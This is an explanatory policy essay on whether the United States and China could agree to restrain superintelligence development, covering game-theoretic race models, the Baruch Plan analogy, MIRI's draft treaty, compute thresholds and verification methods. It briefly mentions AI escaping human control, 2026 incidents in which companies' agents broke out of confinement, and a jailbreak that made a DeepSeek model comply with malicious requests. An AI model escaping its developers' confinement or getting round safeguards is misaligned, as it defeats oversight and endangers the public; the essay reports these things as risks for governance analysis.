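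This argument could make Washington less likely to attack a Chinese project. It does less to ease Chinese fears, because Lonergan and Jensen want the United States to keep investing heavily in AI and to regulate its companies lightly. A long record of staying out of foreign wars might make an American promise more believable, since reputation is part of what constrains a government. But Lonergan and Jensen contrast their strategy with the overseas raids and threats to seize territory in the first year of Trump's second term, and the war with Iran began a month after they published.

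### Whether any promise could survive

Critics reply that no promise could hold once the prize was large enough. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nuclear deterrence will not stop the race if governments fear the loss of sovereignty more than nuclear war, and that trust will not stop it either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a single encounter between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The prospect of wonder weapons makes matters worse.

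Patell and Guest partly agree about the hardest case. They think that if a rival were sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, reassuring that rival might take technical breakthroughs as well as a great deal of political effort. The main disagreement is about how sure rivals are likely to be. At present they have good reason for doubt, and a promise can be useful even if it changes their estimates only slightly. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* identifies a difficulty with relying on this for long. As AGI seems to get closer, less time remains to punish cheating, so perhaps only arrangements that affect what each side receives afterwards can still deter it. RAND advises governments to develop such arrangements before they need them. Holding assets abroad might be one, if the problem of theft could be solved.

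The critics' preferred alternative also depends on promises. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another by threatening sabotage. Such a threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it. China would gain nothing by stopping a dangerous project if it expected American sabotage anyway, or expected the United States to go on and build superintelligence itself.

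American officials may also be reluctant to bind themselves because they want to keep their options open. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, Chessen (2026) examines seven strategies for superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each depends on unsettled assumptions. He warns that committing too early or too late would close off options. That is sensible advice for a government that does not know what is coming, but it is hard to combine with a promise of restraint, because a rival will believe the promise only to the extent that it takes options away.

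## Why rivals might agree to hold back

A rival has to trust the leader's intentions to believe its promise not to abuse an advantage. An agreement that both countries will slow or stop work on the most powerful AI systems may require less trust, because each government could have selfish reasons to keep it. Whether they have such reasons depends largely on how dangerous they think a race would be.

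### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3. If both race, they spend heavily, neither pulls ahead, and each gets only 1. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0.

Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. It earns a country 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and end up with 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950.

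A race might also end in a catastrophe that hurts both countries, such as losing control of a superintelligence. Suppose this would lower each country's payoff by 20, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of it whenever at least one country races. The expected loss is 2, which is subtracted from each country's payoff in every outcome except mutual restraint. In the last column of the table, the chance doubles to 20 per cent if both race.

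| What the countries do | No risk of catastrophe | 10% risk if anyone races | 10% risk if one races, 20% if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −1 each | −3 each |

With a constant 10 per cent risk, a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2. But if the rival races, the country does better by racing as well, with a payoff of −1 rather than −2. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

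If a second racer doubles the risk, a country does best by holding back even when its rival races, because holding back yields −2 and racing yields −3. In principle, the two countries would then not need an agreement.

A risk of only 5 per cent removes the temptation to race alone, because racing alone is worth just 1 more than mutual restraint. Holding back is the best reply to a racing rival only if a second racer would add more than 5 percentage points to the risk. This second condition is harder to believe, since much of the danger may already exist once one country is racing.

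*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, compares the trust dilemma to a nuclear stand-off. In its example, a country loses nothing in peace but loses 2 through retaliation if it strikes first, so it prefers peace. If the enemy will strike anyway, the country loses 4 by striking as well and 5 by waiting. Nuclear powers have faced a similar situation for decades without a nuclear war, though they had missile submarines to reassure them.

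### How RAND models the choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a more general version of the game. Two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one develops AGI and receives a benefit, A. The other can still adopt the technology and receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Any acceleration lowers both countries' payoffs by c, the expected harm from accidents, misuse or war.

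A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c, the expected harm to each country. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a race. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16, so restraint can last only if the expected harm to each country exceeds 16.

In this model, if one country races, the other's best response is always to race too, because the danger, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this result could change if a second racer increased the danger. They also assume that both governments see the same risks and can steer their companies, though the American government can only partly steer its own.

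Governments can also change their minds, so another version of the model has many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Both hold back until one of them cheats, then both accelerate permanently.

This threat can preserve restraint even where a single choice would lead to a race. Suppose the gain is still 16, as in the example, but c is 10. Each country earns 5 a year from AI if both hold back and 4 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 7. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, a year of cheating brings an expected advantage of 1.6, plus the extra income. But it also starts a race that continues until AGI arrives and then brings a loss of 10. Holding back is clearly better, and remains so until the chance of AGI arriving within the year exceeds about 59 per cent.

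This suggests that governments should try to reach an agreement well before AGI seems close. The argument also depends on each side noticing cheating within a year, because otherwise the threat would not deter it.

Root models countries that choose between cooperation and sabotage, and he is less hopeful about repeated dealings. In his model, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes strengthen the incentive to compete, just as wonder weapons do. The prospects for cooperation improve only when he includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others. For example, a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year becomes a 33 per cent chance over 20 years. Root thinks such risks could create the conditions for cooperation to stop AGI from spreading. The two RAND studies disagree about whether repetition helps, but in both of them a shared danger makes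 restraint easier.

### The argument that a race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, tries to refute the case for racing to build superintelligence by starting from the same assumptions. It accepts that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. It argues that, if so, a race would be extremely dangerous, even for the winner.

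The first danger for the United States in a race to superintelligence is a preventive attack by its rivals. They might not attack if they did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing either. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but the data centres would be hard to hide. Rivals might hold off if they expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety. If rivals can steal the leader's work, the leader gains little by racing, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

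The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous and more likely. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. It would probably have to improve very quickly to give its owner a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Methods that controlled last month's system might then fail on this month's, and a race would leave little time to develop new ones.

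Even a superintelligence that stayed under control would give a few people enormous power over their fellow citizens. The United States might therefore lose its own democracy while beating China in the name of democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think checks on compliance could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

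However, the low threshold depends on Katzke and Futerman's view that being left behind is hardly worse than a race. If holding back alone were worth −50, the country would need to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too. They could reply that a race also threatens a country's survival. But their argument would then depend heavily on how likely war and loss of control are, and they deliberately take no position on the likelihood of losing control.

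In another of their examples, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence now, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't, with results they consider just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even though it left some room for cheating.

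Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the trust dilemma by a different route. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, a mutual race 2, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. They then change the payoffs in three steps:

- They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its many dangers. Racing is still the best choice whatever the rival does.
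- They lower the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner might not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Racing no longer beats holding back against a restrained rival.
- They raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, because countries that cooperate could make AI safer and reduce the risk of war.

The last step of the argument assumes that cooperation would work, which is one of the things a supporter of racing denies. But the argument also understates the case for holding back, because it counts the dangers of racing only when both sides race. A country racing alone could lose control of its AI too.

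The strongest argument from proponents of restraint is that racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Proponents also list dangers that better technical control would not remove, such as deliberate misuse and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Societies have to address these through legislation, diplomacy and public debate, which AI cannot speed up very much.

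They warned in 2025 that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling, and argued that no real race to AGI had begun. The second claim is harder to defend now that the White House says America is in an AI race. But the argument for restraint has continued to attract support. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

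### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of an American lead can accept that a close race is dangerous and conclude that the United States should widen its lead. Anthropic argues that if Chinese developers are level or only slightly behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without careful testing. Governments may then hesitate to regulate them. The company hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give democracies time to set rules before China had similar systems.

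Suppose, using RAND's formula, that the leader has a 90 per cent chance of reaching AGI first at a normal pace and a 95 per cent chance if it accelerates. With A − B still at 80, accelerating is worth only 4, compared with 16 for evenly matched countries. A much smaller risk would therefore persuade this leader to slow down than would persuade a country that is barely ahead.

Anthropic also thinks it matters who develops powerful AI first, because an authoritarian government could use it for repression. The company adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Slowing the more careful developers while the less careful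 ones caught up could make everyone less safe.

A lead might also bring bargaining power. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects the talks to achieve most when the United States is well ahead. Kyle Chan has noticed that Beijing is more willing to talk as it seems to fall behind, which gives this view some support.

But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses the time to slow down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete with one another if every Chinese laboratory closed. China also has little reason to sign an agreement that preserves a large American lead, and a lead that looks permanent could provoke the attack that the United States wants to avoid. Anthropic makes a good point about repression, but it also applies to a small group that controlled an American superintelligence.

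A more basic objection to any agreement is that a rival might cheat. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of rivals restraining themselves when they share a danger. It is a poor example, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built a vast biological weapons programme. The convention had no inspections that might have exposed it. A country that kept its word on superintelligence while its rival cheated might not get a chance to recover.

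*Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a later study from RAND, models this problem as a two-stage game. Each country first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A government that fears a catastrophe has some reason not to cheat, because it would suffer too. But that fear is not enough to stop a government trying to reach AGI first, so the other side must be able to detect cheating. If either country doubts that the other will open up its industry to scrutiny, both may stay secretive even though both would prefer restraint.

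Delay also has drawbacks. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI that could prevent one death in a hundred would save 600,000 lives for every year it came sooner. Supporters of speed add that researchers may need powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants, to learn how to control them. In the simple game with a constant 10 per cent risk, mutual restraint is worth 3 and racing alone is worth 2. If delay reduced the value of mutual restraint by more than 1 for each country, each would again have an incentive to race.

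How much the countries lose by holding back depends on what they agree to give up. Katzke and Futerman would restrict only the largest general-purpose projects and leave medical and other civilian AI alone. They think inspectors could tell the two apart, since a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres. This is doubtful, because companies use the same data centres to train the models they sell. Katzke and Futerman admit that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

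### The beliefs that matter most

Much of the disagreement is about the size of the first-mover gain, the risk of losing control and the chance of detecting cheating. The simple game shows how the first two combine. Let T be the value of racing alone before subtracting the risk of catastrophe, and p the chance of catastrophe if anyone races. A country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than 1/(20p + 4 − T). If this threshold is 1 or more, or the denominator is zero or negative, the country should race whatever it expects its rival to do.

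| Value of racing alone (T) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 83% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 6 | 10% | No level is enough |
| 6 | 20% | 50% |

Someone who expects a rapid leap to superintelligence will probably put T at 6 or higher. Katzke and Futerman's best point is that the same person should also raise p, because a rapid leap would be harder to control. Someone who expects slow progress has less reason both to fear catastrophe and to race. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

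Detection matters most when the prize is large. In the row where racing alone is worth 6 and the risk is 10 per cent, cheating is worth 4 if it succeeds, after allowing for the risk, and −1 if the rival finds out early enough to race as well. A 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. If racing alone were worth 24 because it brought lasting dominance, the chance would have to exceed 83 per cent.

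The evidence on these questions is uneven. A lead of six or seven months, much of which a rival can close by copying, suggests that moving first brings a modest gain for now, though automated AI research could change that. The break-ins of 2026 proved that leading companies cannot always confine their own agents, but they are much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure. Satellites can easily spot large data centres but cannot detect a better algorithm.

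The two governments may also disagree about the danger, in which case the more complacent one determines the outcome. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 before subtracting the risk, which China puts at 10 per cent and the United States at 1 per cent. The United States still values racing alone at 3.8 after subtracting the risk, so it races. China would have preferred mutual restraint, but it then does better by racing too.

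Public statements suggest that this could happen, since the essay in *Qiushi* expressed far more alarm about runaway AI than Trump has. Beijing might therefore gain more by sharing evidence of the danger than by offering concessions. But evidence that AI is powerful enough to escape human control may also convince a president that it is worth having first.

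## Proposed agreements and how compliance could be checked

Two governments that both wanted to hold back from developing superintelligent AI would still have to agree on what to stop, who should stop first and how each could check on the other. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same questions about the atomic bomb in 1946 and failed to settle them.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, including uranium mines and enrichment plants, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the control system was working.

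Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would sign a ban, destroy their bombs within three months of its taking effect, and work out the details of control later. The veto would stay.

Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have lost their only advantage under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were building. Neither side did much to reassure the other. The United States tested a bomb at Bikini on 1 July, and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme that he might not have given up on any terms. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the two governments never agreed.

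An AI agreement would raise the same problem and leave much less time to solve it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that gives countries 120 days to find and register their AI chips. If American laboratories stopped training on the first day, a hidden Chinese project could use those four months to close more than half of an American lead of six or seven months. But if everyone kept training until the count was complete, and AI had already tripled the pace of American research, American laboratories would make as much progress in those four months as they used to make in a year.

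Smaller steps would reduce how much either side could lose at once. MIRI's researchers suggest starting with confidence-building measures and working up to the full treaty. But a gradual approach takes time, and they also warn that delay makes AI harder to control.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. It would ban new runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is a low limit given that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ to train. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the data centre and give written approval. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain one with more than 10²³ operations.

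MIRI's draft agreement would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a registered building open to inspectors. It would also restrict research into better training methods, because better methods let a developer do more with the same chips. It allows for exceptions, such as medical AI and self-driving cars. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, but MIRI's draft covers enforcement in much more detail.

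Each government would be responsible for stopping its own companies from violating the agreement. The American precedent is a 1998 law that applies the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms. Under the draft, any training that breaks the limits without permission would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a company could not defend itself by saying it was only trying to build a better chatbot. The US government could also take over a company's chips if it compensated the company.

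Enforcement between governments is much weaker. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, and its decisions would need both votes. Giving each country a veto makes the treaty easier to sign, but it means the council could not act against either of them. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for offenders, and the Soviet Union refused. If China thought the US government was secretly helping an American company, it would have to respond on its own. The draft allows members to go beyond sanctions and disrupt a dangerous project, which would look much like the sabotage that MAIM threatens.

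Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would mean giving up the American lead and might last for decades. China would also have reason to object, because the halt would leave it with weaker existing models and no legal way to train better ones.

### A joint project or a balance of capabilities

Governments could instead build superintelligence together and forbid anyone else to build it. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the halt they propose. Sharing control would reduce each member's fear that another member would use the system against it. But members would need to agree on who could give the system orders, and Chinese staff would learn American methods long before the project finished.

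The American study behind the Baruch Plan recommended spreading atomic plants among several countries, so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. This would work less well for AI because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. A joint project could also lose control of its system, although it would have no close competitor to hurry it.

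A third approach is to keep the main powers roughly level. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, and the signatories scrapped dozens of large warships to meet their limits. Japan came to resent its smaller share and left the treaty at the end of 1936.

The United States now has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China. To reach a ratio of 5:3, it would have to shut down about 90 per cent of its chips or let China increase its stock almost tenfold. Either would be very hard to get through Congress. Even equal computing power would not guarantee equal capabilities, since one country might have much better algorithms.

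### Checking who trains what

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a country declares is what it claims to be, and that the country is not doing more in secret.

The first step is to find the chips. Only a few factories can make the best ones, so governments could record each new chip and track it to its data centre. To find chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, electricity use, tip-offs and spying. Small errors matter. If China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, as the Institute for Progress estimates, missing one in a thousand would leave 4,600 unaccounted for. Running at a fairly typical 40 per cent of their top speed, those chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two months.

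Inspectors then have to find out what the known chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Devices attached to the network could record the data passing between chips and show whether it matched the declared work. Power meters could give a separate estimate of how much work the chips had done. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. If inspectors could measure this only to within 10 per cent, the owner could hide a run more than three times MIRI's limit, compared with about a third of the limit if they could measure it to within 1 per cent.

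To let inspectors check a declared training run, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data it used in between. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on chips they trust and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 2 per cent of the intervals, checking 100 of them would expose it about 87 per cent of the time. However, researchers still have to solve two problems. Honest calculations can give slightly different results on different chips, and a dishonest developer might design its code or data to pass the check.

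Inspectors also need to visit sites, at least to check that nobody has bypassed the meters. MIRI's draft borrows the "challenge inspection" from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which one member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another. No member requested one in that convention's first 25 years. MIRI's version would require the council's approval, so on a plain reading the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory.

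Staff may report violations that monitoring instruments miss. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 92 per cent. With 50 people, it falls to 22 per cent, so AI that replaced most of the staff would make the project easier to hide. In a police state, the chance that any one person will talk may be far below 0.5 per cent. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its true scale only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

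Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six "layers", so that one can catch what another misses.

| Layer | Could governments use it now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Only in early forms | Inspectors may not trust the manufacturer, and older chips may need replacing |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | No | The strongest versions need new hardware |
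| Power meters and other sensors | No, the analysis needs more research | Inspectors need separate, trusted chips to check the results |
| Whistle-blowers | Yes | A loyal or frightened staff may stay silent |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Yes | Other countries cannot easily check its findings |

They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but they expect cheats to be able to evade the technical layers until much more research is done. That leaves the three layers that depend on people and spies. If each independently had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have about a 66 per cent chance. In the simple model of a race between two countries, a 20 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter cheating for a modest prize, but deterring a bid for lasting dominance took more than 83 per cent.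 Today's methods might therefore protect an agreement only while superintelligence does not seem likely to bring lasting dominance.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) also examines the problem. Miles Brundage worked on both this report and Baker's, and Aaron Scher of MIRI contributed to the Oxford report. Few people specialise in this subject, so these studies are less independent than they look, and any agreement among them is weaker evidence as a result.

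### Why limits on computing power may not last

Compliance would be easier to check if dangerous models needed enormous numbers of chips, but Anthropic's recent models suggest that they may not. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that some of these models advanced the frontier. He added that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, not only from more computing power, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家).

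The table gives the number of H100s that could complete a run in 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed.

| Operations | Where the figure comes from | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft requires approval above this level | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft bans new runs above this level | 290 |
| 10²⁵ | Anthropic now recommends that American regulation start here | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | California's AI safety law starts here | 29,000 |

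A treaty that set its limit at 10²⁶ would not have covered most of the year's new Claude models. McCandlish gave a similar warning about American regulation. Lower limits cover more models, but compliance is harder to check. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but a project could break MIRI's limit with a few hundred.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's figures bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring chips. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't help much if smaller models are also dangerous.

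MIRI's limit is 10²⁴ operations, a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, so it would probably have stopped these models too. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in just over four years a developer would need only 10²⁴ operations to do what takes 10²⁶ today. If AI made algorithms improve three times faster, this would take about 17 months.

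This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to improve frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview and watch. But the draft agreement would let people keep running existing models, and the strongest of those already do some of their developers' research. Scher and colleagues concede that if AI can automate much of its own development, governments would also have to control how people use existing models. Inspectors would then have to examine what people ask the models to do, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

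Governments could try to limit capability directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers compare "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies could agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, so a limit on it avoids part of the problem with counting operations.

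But a limit on loss misses what a model learns in later training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capability, while o3 had a worse loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan prefers to combine several checks, including tests of finished models, resident auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. These checks measure danger better, but a treaty based on them would require each country to let foreigners examine its best models.

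### The "dead zone" and the cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think governments will refuse inspections of this kind. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors cannot tell military work from civilian work without being allowed to see too much. The same model may plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army. To find out which, inspectors might need the algorithms, the training data and details of how the owner uses the model, which would reveal commercial and military secrets. Nuclear inspections are less of a threat because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's other weapons.

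MIRI's draft avoids half of this problem because its limits apply to both military and civilian work, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. But a developer would have to show international staff all the code and data for any run that needed approval, and Vaynman and Volpe expect states to reject that kind of exposure. Baker and colleagues hope to build devices that check the data in private and report only whether the owner followed the rules. Each side would still have to be convinced that the devices were not secretly passing its data to the other. Vaynman and Volpe call the barriers insurmountable, which seems right until such devices exist but is too strong as a permanent claim.

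One proposal is to keep military AI recognisable rather than try to control AI itself. The leading states and companies would form a "cartel" whose members put digital watermarks in their military systems, run them on separate hardware and design them to explain their decisions. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same rules to buy its military technology.

The precedent they give is the long-range rocket. In the 1960s the superpowers based nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. This made the two easy to tell apart, though nobody had planned it to help arms control.

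Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join an agreement for financial reasons. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in sales. Military contracts could give AI companies a similar incentive.

The cartel would do little to stop a company from building superintelligence, and an army might secretly use a civilian model that had no watermark. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the plan works only if secret leads are short and the first country to reach AGI cannot use it to eliminate its rivals. The plan is therefore better suited to ordinary military competition than to a bid for a decisive advantage.

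They also doubt that one country could impose rules on everyone, because they think AI lacks the bottlenecks that made nuclear technology easier to control. Their main evidence is DeepSeek's success despite American export controls. MIRI's plan, by contrast, relies on such bottlenecks, including ASML's chipmaking machines. Both views have some support, since the controls have held back China's hardware much more than its models.

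The table compares the four designs. Only the halt has a detailed treaty text, so the other rows describe likely forms.

| Design | What it limits | Who belongs | Who enforces it | What happens to a company that defies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Large training runs, groups of chips and some research | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Each government at home, and other members abroad | Its government stops the work and prosecutes |
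| Joint project | All large projects except the shared one | The countries that run the project | The members, by controlling chip supplies | It loses its chips or has to join |
| Balance of capabilities | Each country's share of computing power | The leading AI powers | Each rival, by expanding if another cheats | Its government cuts its share |
| Cartel | Military AI that looks civilian | Leading states and companies | The members, by refusing trade and contracts | It loses military customers |

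### The politics of binding limits

The US government opposes international limits on AI. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to pause development or create new global bodies.

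The heads of the leading companies argued the opposite at the same meeting. Business Standard's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked governments for safeguards, and that Amodei wanted countries to work out how to verify what models can do. But governments would have to negotiate any treaty, and neither man proposed giving a foreign inspector power over his company's training runs.

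China says it supports international governance, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He encouraged the use of open models and warned against "digital hegemony". This is very different from agreeing to a halt, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and free choice would be hard to reconcile with a council of two countries deciding who could train AI. A country that is behind also has more to gain from rules that spread technology than from a halt.

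The UN has taken smaller steps. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The panel can advise governments but cannot inspect data centres, and its remit excludes military AI. Secretary-General António Guterres now wants a wider framework with independent oversight. Britain plans to seek common global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Washington and Beijing agreed in September on a dialogue and an incident channel of their own, but neither limits what anyone can build.

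The Sanders–Casar bill in Congress would go much further than any of these. Besides banning superintelligence, it would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. A company that broke the law could be dissolved, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in the Republican Congress of the time, and Trump could veto it if the next Congress passed it.

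The ban would bind American companies whether or not China stopped too. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to address this, but the United States would lose some of its bargaining power by stopping first.

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their proposed treaty does not have enough political support today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments want to cooperate and examines how they could check compliance. Baker and colleagues think a disaster or a near miss could change minds quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. The year after that crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under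 water, which they could detect without inspections. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. A first AI treaty might likewise cover only the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and leave out smaller projects and research.
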